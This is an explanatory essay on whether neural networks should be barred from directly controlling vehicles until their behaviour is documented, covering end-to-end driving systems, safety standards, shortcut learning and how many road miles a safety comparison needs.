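# Should neural networks be barred from directly controlling vehicles until their behaviour is well documented?

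## What the proposed bar would cover

The proposed bar would prevent any neural network from directly controlling a vehicle until the network's behaviour is well documented. A network has direct control if its output reaches the steering, brakes and accelerator with no independent check able to overrule it. Neural networks now steer, brake and accelerate cars on public roads. A neural network is software whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Its makers can print out every weight and still be unable to predict what the car will do in a situation they never tried, or to explain afterwards why it acted as it did.

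The scope of the bar depends on the definitions of "directly controlling" and "well documented". Cars differ widely in what other systems sit between the network's output and the car's controls, and "well documented" can mean anything from a description of the training data to a full account of the network's internal workings.

### How a network comes to drive a car

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a small system that illustrates most parts of the method. Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a network to steer from a single front-facing camera. To collect training data, they recorded people driving, using three cameras behind the windscreen to film the road and a computer to log the driver's steering. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of recordings, made in sun, rain, fog and snow. They kept only the stretches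 in which the driver was holding a lane, took ten frames from each second of video, and paired each frame with the steering command at that instant. They wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r becomes infinite when the car goes straight.

During training the network receives a frame and computes a steering command. A program compares that command with the human's and adjusts the weights slightly so that the gap shrinks. Over N frames, the quantity it tries to make small is the mean squared error,

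(1/N) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

where ŝᵢ is the network's command for frame i and sᵢ is the command it should have given. Nobody labels the lane markings or the edge of the road. Whatever the network picks up about them, it picks up because doing so brings its steering closer to the driver's.

Good drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so a network trained only to copy their well-centred driving would drift slowly off the road. The NVIDIA team therefore added images of the car shifted or turned away from its lane, and paired each with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds.

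After training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network in the test car turned video into steering 30 times a second. Not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another, it steered about 98 percent of the time on a typical drive between two towns in New Jersey, which would leave a human steering for about 36 seconds of a half-hour trip. Bojarski and colleagues ended by listing work they had yet to do, including finding methods to verify that the network was robust.

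Newer networks often output more than a steering angle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists steering and throttle commands, waypoints (a series of positions for the car to pass through) and trajectories (the car's planned motion over the next few seconds). If the output is a trajectory, separate software called the controller works out the steering, throttle and braking needed to follow it, and the actuators carry these out. The type of output matters for the bar because other software can test a trajectory for collisions, or for leaving the road, before the car moves. A steering command alone is much harder to test because its effect depends on the car's speed and position.

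### Modular and end-to-end systems

The older way to build driving software is as a modular system, split into stages with defined interfaces. Perception finds the lanes, cars and pedestrians, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. Any of these stages can be a neural network rather than hand-written code. Engineers like modular systems because each stage has a clear job and they can test it on its own. The drawback is that each stage, when it passes on its output, discards information that a later stage might have used.

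In an end-to-end system, all the parts, from perception to planning, are trained together to improve the final driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI software at Tesla, gave the company's reasons for this approach in an October 2025 post, translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). He compares a flock of chickens that wants to cross the road with a group of geese that only wants to stay where it is. A programmer designing the interface between perception and planning would have to invent a category for that difference, and for countless others. A network trained as a whole can learn its own way to pass that information along.

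The two designs overlap. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate stages, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. These systems count as end-to-end because training adjusts those stages to improve the driving plan. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the leading US robotaxi service, has such a system. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), error signals flow back through the entire model during training, but the model also produces explicit objects and a map of the road that other software can check. Tesla's network, which Elluswamy describes as running from camera pixels to control commands, can also produce a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene for engineers to inspect. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that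 both camps exaggerate their differences, partly for marketing reasons.

Intermediate stages help only as far as people can read them. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on vehicle safety, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that engineers need some structure in the middle that lets them "wiretap" what is happening. They can't do that with an interface full of learned numbers. A bar on systems called "end-to-end" would be easy to dodge, because a company could add an intermediate output, readable or not, and call its system modular. A better test would be to ask what can overrule the network.

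### From ALVINN to the robotaxi

Neural networks have steered vehicles for decades. ALVINN, a network from 1989, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 inputs from a camera and a laser range finder, 29 units in the middle, and 45 output units for directions from sharp left to sharp right. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. It then followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. At a fork it could swing between the two branches, because each looked like a road. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a later version learned to take over the steering in under five minutes from a human driver's example.

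NVIDIA's system revived the idea with far more data and computing power. In the same year, George Hotz's start-up comma.ai tried to sell a similar system, the comma one, an add-on box that would replace the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and handle lane-keeping and following distance. On 27 October 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sent Hotz a letter and a list of questions. He dropped the product the next day. Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) quotes his complaint that the regulator had opened with threats and made no attempt at dialogue.

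The letter urged comma.ai to delay sales "unless and until you can ensure it is safe", but did not forbid the device. The attached order contained 15 questions, which Tatarevic (2016) goes through one by one in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. NHTSA asked on which roads, at what speeds, and in what traffic and weather the device could operate safely, and what testing or analysis supported the answer. It also asked about installation, the missing mirror, and what would happen in an unsupported car. None of the questions concerned the network's internal workings. Tatarevic thought that a company weeks from launch could have answered them in a day. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* also denies that NHTSA meant to shut the company down, but it notes that Hotz had to answer under oath and could have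 to pay up to $21,000 a day if he did not answer, which may have frightened him.

Tesla moved to an end-to-end design around the end of 2023. Elluswamy defends the change partly on the grounds that some driving judgements are hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane. Most people can tell by looking, and a network can learn the answer from what they do. By his count, the network must reduce roughly two billion pieces of input to the next steering and acceleration commands without relying on accidental patterns in the data.

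Waymo has moved partly in the same direction, replacing many small models with a few large ones, but it rejects pure end-to-end systems. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that such systems risk "black box failures" and describes a separate layer that checks every trajectory before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that at Waymo's scale, these systems cannot "meet our safety bar". Waymo has tried them, which gives his statement some weight, but it also competes with Tesla, and Waymo's post gives no test results for the designs it rejects. The post also calls the route from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", which Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) interprets as a jab at Tesla.

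By late 2026, these systems are an ordinary part of traffic in some cities. Waymo was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas in October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. State data show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla sells its end-to-end system to private owners, who must supervise it, and Elluswamy said in early 2026 that the company was also running robotaxis in Austin, Texas, with no safety driver. The British company Wayve supplies end-to-end software to carmakers including Nissan, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

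### Where the network sits

These products are usually sorted by level of automation, on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International. At level 2, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed, while a human driver must supervise and stays responsible. Tesla's product for private owners is at this level. At level 3, the software drives in certain conditions but can call on the human to take over. At level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, the software does all the driving with no human expected to supervise, but only within set operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions.

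The levels define who is responsible for the driving. They don't specify whether the software is a neural network or whether anything can overrule it. The bar therefore needs a different classification, based on the four places a network can occupy in a car.

A neural network in a vehicle may handle only perception, finding lanes and pedestrians for planning software written by people. It may propose a plan to a separate component, which engineers call a runtime guard, that can block or replace the plan. It may also control the car directly, either under a human supervisor who can take the wheel or alone.

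How much the bar forbids depends on what counts as an independent check. A loose definition would include any human or machine that can overrule the network. A strict one would require the check to act before the car does, and would exclude any network whose behaviour is undocumented. A human supervisor would not meet the strict definition, because the driver sees an error only after the car has begun to make it.

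| Place of the network | What can overrule it | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | A planner that people wrote | Allowed | Allowed |
| Proposing a plan to a checker | Separate software, before the car acts | Allowed | Allowed if the checker is itself well documented |
| Commanding under a human supervisor | The driver, after the car has begun to act | Allowed | Forbidden until documented |
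| Commanding alone | Nothing | Forbidden until documented | Forbidden until documented |

Both readings of the bar would allow neural networks used only for perception, because these networks issue no commands. This may seem lenient, since even a faultless planner will drive on if the network misses a pedestrian. But a rule broad enough to cover perception would probably also cover the camera-based emergency braking in many ordinary cars.

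Waymo's cars have a checker, so they pass on the loose reading. Waymo describes that checker as "AI-based" and says it enforces hard physical limits and traffic laws with the help of learned methods. The same large model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Whether the fleet would pass the strict reading depends on how separate the checker is and how well Waymo has documented it. In his post on Tesla's system, Elluswamy mentions no component that can overrule the network. On his description, the network controls customers' cars under a human supervisor and controls the cars in Austin alone. The Dutch approval of Tesla's system, which relies on such a supervisor, would stand only under the loose reading.

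### What "well documented" could mean

A company might document a network by recording the data, design and training procedure it used to build it. Bojarski and colleagues did this rather well. Their paper gives the number of layers, the hours of driving and the quantity that training minimised, but a reader still cannot tell from it what the car will do if, for example, a mattress falls off the lorry in front.

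Behavioural documentation addresses that question more directly. It is a tested record of what a system does across stated conditions, including how and how often it fails. NHTSA sought the beginnings of such a record when it asked comma.ai in which conditions the device was safe and how Hotz knew. Waymo's internal approval process also requires evidence of this kind. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before a major software update, a new city or a new vehicle, though Waymo both builds the system and decides whether it is ready.

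The most demanding kind is mechanistic understanding, an account of how the network's internal computation produces its behaviour, good enough to predict new cases. ALVINN was small enough for researchers to begin building such an account. Pomerleau drew the weights of single units in its middle layer and could tell what they did. One responded to a road in either of two positions and steered the output towards a slight left or a slight right accordingly. When he trained the network on roads of varying width, he found a unit that responded only to the road's left edge. NVIDIA's network had some 27 million connections. Its team looked at the activity of the first two layers, which showed the outline of an unpaved road and, for a picture of a forest, mostly noise. This is informative, but far from enough to predict what the car will do. Engineers at the driverless-car company Motional, with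 colleagues at MIT, have since published a method in *Nature* for making driving networks easier to interpret.

The word *behaviour* suggests that the bar requires documentation of how a network behaves, which is also the most sensible reading. A record of how the network was built would be too easy to supply and would prove too little. Requiring an understanding of the network's internal mechanisms would set the threshold so high that the bar might never be lifted.

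### The argument in steps

Few people have asked for anything as sweeping as the bar. NHTSA asked one small company to wait. A writer at Hackaday came closer in 2016, noting that society could keep such systems off the streets until someone proved them safe enough to take full control. But the writer left the choice to readers as an open question. The critics Yoshida interviewed in 2025 also stop short of a ban. Koopman calls end-to-end learning "seductive" and dangerous for safety. Missy Cummings, who studies AI and robotics at George Mason University, wants companies to back each claim about their cars with test results, but she also wants the technology to mature through careful operation on the road. The argument below therefore reconstructs the best case for the bar, and these people might not accept all of it.

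1. A neural network with direct control of a car can kill or injure people, including people who never chose to ride in it.
2. Its makers cannot work out its behaviour from its weights, so they cannot show that it is safe in the way engineers usually do for software.
3. Miles driven without serious harm do not close that gap by themselves, least of all for rare events and unfamiliar conditions.
4. A separate check that can overrule the network before the car acts closes enough of the gap for the network to propose plans. (The strict reading adds that a human supervisor does not.)
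5. Good behavioural documentation would also close it, and companies can produce such documentation within a reasonable time.
6. The bar would prevent more harm than it caused.

Therefore, no neural network should have direct control of a vehicle until its behaviour is well documented.

Premises 3 and 5 are in tension. Behavioural documentation consists largely of tests and driving records, so a supporter who distrusts accumulated miles has to explain what else the documentation would contain to make it trustworthy. If there is no good answer, premise 5 fails and the bar becomes a permanent ban.

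Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, disputed premise 6 in Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016). He argued that regulators should forbid black-box networks only once they know them to be dangerous, which would put the burden of proof on the regulators. He compared a conventional system that its makers fully understand, with one safety incident every 100,000 miles, to a network that they barely understand, with one every 150,000. Templeton did not think the choice between them was obvious. His example assumes that the network's incident rate is already known, but that rate is a large part of what would have to be documented before the bar was lifted.

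When he wrote in 2016, the bar would have delayed products that hardly anyone used, but today it would also take working systems off the road. Even under the loose reading, it would ban any car controlled by a network alone until the maker produced the documents. Under a strict reading that didn't count Waymo's checker, it would halt those 357,000 rides a week in California, and many of the passengers would presumably go back to cars with human drivers.

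## Why opacity weakens the usual safety argument

Engineers usually show that software is safe with a chain of documents that leads from a hazard to a test result, which an outside assessor can follow in either direction. When a network learns its behaviour from data, some of the links are missing, and this is much of the case for barring neural networks from directly controlling vehicles.

### The chain engineers rely on

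Engineers designing an ordinary cruise control, with no learning in it, start with the hazard that the car might keep pulling forward after the driver brakes. They turn this into a requirement, for example that the cruise control must stop sending power commands to the engine within a tenth of a second of the driver touching the brake pedal. A designer assigns the job to two components, one that reads the pedal and one that sets the power. A programmer writes the few lines of code needed, and a tester presses the pedal at many different speeds and times the response. If a car on the road ever keeps pulling forward after the driver brakes, an investigator can trace the failure back to the lines of code responsible.

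Carmakers follow this procedure under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades hazards from A to D, and developers must use more rigorous methods as the grade rises. ISO 26262 is based on a general standard, IEC 61508, which also covers other equipment such as factory machinery. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a guide for people who assess software against the general standard. According to the guide, each safety requirement should have its own identifier and be testable on its own, and the assessor should be able to trace any piece of code, design or test back to a requirement.

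### Which links learning breaks

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) looked for places where machine learning did not fit the standard's first edition. A second edition came out in 2018, but the gaps they found are still easy to see in a car's pedestrian detector.

The hazard is still clear, that the car might hit someone, and it leads to a broad requirement to identify pedestrians. But ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can then specify completely what the component must do, and nobody can completely describe what a pedestrian looks like. Rules can capture part of it. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall, which software could use to discard some false detections, but which can't distinguish a person from a postbox. The rest has to come from examples, so the training set, which is always incomplete, takes the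 place of the specification.

No line of code corresponds to the requirement either. In the cruise control, a reviewer can read the lines that respond to the brake pedal. In the network, the weights that help to detect pedestrians also help to detect other objects, and a reviewer learns very little from reading them. Salay and colleagues checked the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual units of software and found that about 40 percent did not apply to a learned component. One of these forbids programmers to use a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no meaning in a network. Engineers could adapt some others, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together. Techniques that treat the software as a closed box, such as testing it with extreme values, applied unchanged. But most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for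 the lower hazard grades.

The effects of a repair are also harder to contain in a neural network. A programmer who finds a fault in conventional cruise control software changes a few lines and retests whatever depends on them. Engineers who find that a network misses pedestrians at dusk add dusk examples and retrain it, which changes weights that the network also uses at noon. Training can produce a different solution even when the data stay the same, and Salay and colleagues warn that a slightly different training set can arbitrarily rearrange the internal structure of an end-to-end network. An assessment made before retraining is therefore weak evidence about the retrained network. Koopman told Yoshida that if Waymo switched to end-to-end learning, its robotaxi would be "a completely different vehicle", and that he would distrust any claim that the old safety data still applied. In the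 same article, Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, said that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong is nearly impossible.

Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components, with programmers writing the structure that connects them. NVIDIA's steering network was their example of what the standard should discourage. They did not want to exclude machine learning altogether, because hand-written code does badly at tasks that nobody can fully specify. The main weakness of the argument from traceability is that a pedestrian detector made entirely of rules could be perfectly documented and still miss people whom a network would have detected.

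### How the standards have responded

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reworked the software requirements of ISO 26262 one by one for learned components and proposed new ones to fill the gaps. Its conclusion still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy".

IEC 61508 is stricter about AI, at least on paper. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, says the 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at every higher level, which is weaker than a prohibition. The rating also fits driving networks poorly, because the standard describes AI as supporting supervisory actions. The post reports finding no mention of AI in ISO 26262 and argues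 that, in theory, IEC 61508's rating should then apply to cars, although carmakers already seemed to be using AI widely.

A new edition is nearly finished: voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, though the standard was still in development (IEC, 2026). The draft sorts AI into three "software technology classes" according to how far existing safety standards can cover it. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the scope that the British standards body put out for comment, applies the standard to class I software, but to class II only with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft of Part 3, which covers software, includes class III but no explanation of what developers must do about it. A large driving network would be hard to place in class I, so it would probably need the companion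 document. One part of that document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains example applications, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

The new software part also contains requirements on regression testing, according to the IEC (2026) summary of Part 3. In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests after every change to check whether anything has stopped working. This suits retrained networks well, but it can only catch damage in situations that existing tests cover.

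In 2024, ISO and IEC published joint guidance on AI in safety systems, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The guidance lists problems in checking AI, including the lack of a specification written in advance, behaviours that engineers can't separate from one another, and the limits of test coverage. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the guidance, Ladkin (2024) says that how to verify learned components in safety-critical systems is an open question. ISO has since added a document specifically on AI in road vehicles, but the traditional chain has mostly been supplemented with other kinds of evidence rather than restored.

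### From a yellow raincoat to a wrong decision

The missing links matter more because networks often learn a rule that works on the training data but isn't the one their makers intended. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut may go unnoticed until the network is used in situations that differ from those it was trained on, a change known as distribution shift.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example based on a type of failure his team found in an early perception system. The system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. In fair-weather footage, yellow things are mostly road signs and hardly ever people. Treating yellow as the mark of a road sign therefore reduces errors, and training favours any pattern that does so.

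An ordinary test might not reveal the problem. Suppose the engineers test the network on footage set aside from the same drives, which shows 10,000 pedestrians, five of them in yellow. A network that misses only those five scores 99.95 percent. The car later approaches a child in a yellow raincoat at the kerb. The perception stage labels the child as a sign, so the prediction stage predicts no movement and the planning stage keeps the car at the same speed. Both later stages have worked correctly on the label they received. In an end-to-end system, the same association could affect the steering and braking without producing a label for anyone to check.

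A similar failure happened on a real road in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, reports Cruise's explanation that a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected correct readings from the lidar, a laser sensor. Many experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car that also carried radar and cameras. Cruise traced the cause, which counts against the idea that learned faults are always untraceable. But it did so after the crash, and in a modular system, which is easier to inspect.

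Koopman thinks that companies trying to solve this with more data will run out of money and patience before they stop meeting surprises, because familiar things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the sign, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. A network may have been trained on thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs without having learned that difference.

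Each such case may be very rare, but there are many of them. Suppose there are 100,000 different situations that each arise once in 10 billion miles. A car will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles. A company that has collected 10 million miles of data will have seen about 100 of them, so even if it fixes all of those, 99.9 percent of the situations remain unfixed. These figures are invented, and real situations overlap enough for a network to generalise from one to another, but its makers can't work out from the weights how far it will generalise.

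### What a passed test can predict

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) base a general argument about regulation on this difficulty. A safety test covers only a few cases. To draw conclusions about all the others, they argue, the regulator needs a causal theory that links what happened in the test to what will happen in use.

Crash tests have such a theory. American regulations test cars mainly at 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). By Newton's second law, F = ma, the force on a car in a crash is its mass times its deceleration. At a lower speed the deceleration is smaller, so the force is smaller. A car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should therefore protect them at 40 km/h, although nobody has crashed it at that speed. Stanovsky and colleagues present this as a simplification, and they make a similar argument about drug trials, where biology and chemistry guide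 the choice of patients.

Deep learning has no equivalent. If a network stops the car for a man in a grey coat at noon, the regulator doesn't know which features of the scene caused this, so can't tell which other scenes would also make it stop. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy whose maker tests whether it refuses dangerous requests. Every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", so a model that refuses any request containing that word passes. It later tells a child how to make a bomb because the child didn't say "help". A bigger test would rule out this shortcut, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether the model had learned another.

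They conclude that high-risk uses of deep learning should require human intervention and approval unless there is a major technical advance. For cars, this would be stricter than the bar, which a company could lift by documenting its network's behaviour well. A supporter of the bar who accepts their whole argument would have to distrust any documentation based on tests, and would then have no obvious way to end the bar.

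The argument claims too much. A factory inspector can estimate how many light bulbs will fail by testing a random sample, without knowing why bulbs fail. The estimate holds as long as future bulbs come from the same production line. Similarly, a long enough record of driving in Phoenix can support a prediction about more driving there, but the prediction becomes unreliable when the weather, the city or the software changes. Stanovsky and colleagues also require only the best available theory, not a complete one, since they accept that regulators approve drugs whose side effects nobody can explain. Their argument is stronger against broad safety claims based on narrow tests than against a claim limited to conditions that the company has sampled thoroughly and keeps monitoring.

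### What the critics want instead

Koopman and Cummings have supplied much of the case for the bar, but they propose other remedies. In 2016, Koopman said that engineers don't know how to write requirements for machine learning (*Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, IEEE Spectrum). He proposed that carmakers justify their systems to an independent agency, including how well their training and test data represented the places where the cars would drive. He has since become more insistent that test results alone are not enough. In June 2026 he told James (*Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, 2026) that there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety", and that many AI developers don't understand safety engineering.

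Koopman also thinks that, outside tightly restricted conditions, robotaxis are not yet viable without remote assistants, the staff a car can contact when it is unsure what to do. This leaves a serious gap, as he acknowledges, because the car must first detect that it needs help. Learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a network that mistook a child for a sign would not call for help.

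In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) comes closer to supporting a bar. She argues that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems "without significant human oversight". Taken literally, that would rule out driverless cars unless remote staff count as oversight. But she also warns that demanding perfection could limit the benefits, and asks for clear criteria and testing protocols. She judged the driverless cars of 2021 to be at level 6 on NASA's nine-level scale of technical readiness. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment; level 7 requires a realistic one. In a later article for IEEE Spectrum, she says she is not calling for a ban on autonomous vehicles, and calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause on AI. She wants regulators to set operating boundaries and issue permits.

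*Driving Intelligence* (Bishop and Seiberth, 2026) traces the technology from early computer vision to end-to-end networks. Its last chapter is titled "Green Lights Ahead!", which suggests that Bishop and Seiberth are not calling for a ban.

### Safety as a property of the whole vehicle

Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) answer the safety objection in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, a paper from Wayve, whose business depends on end-to-end driving. They maintain that learned driving is "not uniquely challenged" by safety-critical requirements, and that an assessor should judge the design and testing of the whole vehicle, of which the network is only one part. Simpler, interpretable methods could guard against specific failures, even if they could never drive the car themselves. The rest of the evidence would come from a large and changing body of driving data, and they point to medicine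 as a precedent. They admit that how to recheck a retrained network quickly is an open question.

Engineers have long built safe machines from parts that fail. A car has two brake circuits because either can leak. Nobody needs to predict which will leak, or when, as long as the other still works. By the same reasoning, a carmaker could use a network it doesn't fully understand if something else reliably caught the network's mistakes.

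This is a good reply to a ban on neural networks in cars, but the proposed bar is narrower. Hawke and colleagues also don't claim that connecting a network straight to the vehicle's actuators would solve driving. Their list of unsolved problems includes getting a learned driver to detect its own uncertainty, so that a simpler system can take over and stop the car, and telling apart the causes of a failure. A car might run a red light because bad weather hid it, or because the network misclassified the light as meant for other traffic. Wayve's argument therefore supports the bar's exemption for checked networks, but gives little help to a company whose cars have no check.

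A separate check can also supply some of the causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing. A car's braking distance is roughly v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 3.5 metres from 25 km/h. If ordinary code blocks any plan that leaves less room than the braking distance, engineers can test it at a few speeds and predict what it will do at others. But the code needs accurate information about what lies ahead, and if it relies on the network that mistook the child for a sign, it may make the same mistake.

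Backup works only if the parts don't fail together, and opacity makes this hard to establish. Salay and colleagues suggest using several pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. But two networks trained on different fair-weather footage could both miss pedestrians in yellow coats. Cruise's robotaxi had several kinds of sensor, yet one model's wrong estimate still overrode a correct lidar reading. Cummings gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which combined a well-proven airframe with immature new control software. The airframe's long record didn't show whether the software was ready. Anyone who argues that the vehicle as a whole is safe needs to name the part that catches the network's errors and show that it doesn't share them.

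### Human drivers are opaque too

Opponents of the bar can also point out that nobody understands the inner workings of a human driver, yet authorities license people after a practical test that usually lasts less than an hour. They can argue that if this is enough for a human, a network with a far longer driving record should also qualify.

A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people. A candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a grey coat will also stop for one in yellow, because the candidate learned what a person is long before learning to drive. The examiner roughly understands why performance on the test predicts later driving, and knows people's weaknesses as well as their abilities. Drivers get tired, drunk and distracted in ways that everyone recognises, and lawmakers have had a century to respond with alcohol limits and rules on driving hours.

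People also cope with situations nobody taught them about. Cummings points out that drivers can work out where a lane marking runs under snow, or recognise a stop sign half hidden by leaves. Koopman once slowed down because something looked wrong about a dog in the middle of the road and a person standing at the roadside. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see, and he would have caught the leash if he had driven between them. He accepts that human drivers have edge cases too, and that they "muddle through". Some don't, and neither he nor Cummings measures how often people succeed where a network would fail. The comparison shows why an examiner can learn more from a short test of a person than of a network, but not that people drive better.

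Failures also spread differently. Suppose each of 3,000 human drivers has a 1 percent chance of being someone who ignores a school bus's stop sign. About 30 will, give or take ten or so. If 3,000 cars instead run identical software with a 1 percent chance of having this fault, the expected number of faulty cars is also 30, but the actual number will be either zero or 3,000.

Waymo's cars, for example, would slow or stop for a school bus and then sometimes drive on while children might be crossing, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo attributed this to a software issue but did not specify whether a neural network was at fault. The December recall covered 3,000 vehicles, according to Education Week (2026), and schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded violations.

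A shared fault is also easier to notice, because it turns up in several places, and one update can correct every car, whereas no authority can retrain every human driver overnight. Waymo sent out its update on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers do. But the Austin school district recorded another violation on 12 January, its 24th, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Koopman takes the episode as a sign that retraining may not fix a bad habit, and he speculates that end-to-end learning is part of the reason.

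Human failures are not fully independent either. Fog, ice and New Year's Eve drinking each affect many drivers at once. If Waymo is right about its average performance, a fleet with a shared fault could still illegally pass fewer stopped school buses than the same number of human drivers would. Copying the same software to every car changes how bad the worst case can be, which is a reason for a company to put each new version on a few cars before sending it to thousands. It can do that with or without the bar.

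## What road miles and crash records can show

Brad Templeton compares an opaque neural network that has one incident every 150,000 miles with a conventional system that has one every 100,000. Anyone who would choose the network is trusting its record instead of an explanation of how it works. This is the most direct challenge to the proposed bar, because if a good enough record makes understanding unnecessary, a network's opacity is no reason to bar it from controlling a vehicle. But someone first has to measure both rates, which requires enough miles of driving.

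### Telling two systems apart

Suppose a regulator knows the conventional system's incident rate and wants to find out whether the network has a lower one. Over some distance, the conventional system has E incidents on average, and the network has two-thirds as many if Templeton's figure is right. The actual counts vary by chance. If incidents are independent of one another, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average.

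The regulator sets a pass mark, a number of incidents that the network must not exceed. For 95 percent confidence, a network no better than the conventional system should pass by luck only 5 percent of the time, which puts the pass mark 1.645 standard deviations below E. For 80 percent power, a network as good as Templeton's should pass 80 percent of the time, which puts the pass mark 0.842 standard deviations above 2E/3. Both conditions hold when

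E − 1.645√E = 2E/3 + 0.842√(2E/3)

Dividing by √E and rearranging gives √E = 3 × (1.645 + 0.687) ≈ 7.0, so E ≈ 49. At one incident per 100,000 miles, the test takes 4.9 million miles. The network should have about 33 incidents over that distance, and it passes with 37 or fewer. If the regulator doesn't know either rate in advance, each system has to drive about 9 million miles.

A large robotaxi company can manage this easily. In the spring of 2026 Waymo's driverless cars covered 5 million miles about every nine days. For incidents as common as Templeton's, then, a regulator can learn which system has fewer without understanding either of them. (Templeton didn't define an incident, and the comparison would mislead if the network's incidents were rarer but worse.)

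Deaths are much rarer. An op-ed quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* puts US road deaths at more than 39,000 a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a network causes a third fewer deaths, the regulator again needs the distance over which human drivers would cause 49, which at that rate is about 4.1 billion miles. The distance depends heavily on how much safer the network is.

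| What the record has to show | Average count at the worse rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| A third fewer incidents than 1 per 100,000 miles | 49 | 4.9 million |
| 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers | 144 | 12 billion |
| A third fewer deaths | 49 | 4.1 billion |
| 80 percent fewer deaths | 6.3 | 525 million |

### A record without deaths

A company with no deaths at all would still need to drive 250 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is e^(−λm). That chance falls to 5 percent when λm equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. After m miles without a death, the company can therefore be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3/m, which equals the human rate when m is 250 million.

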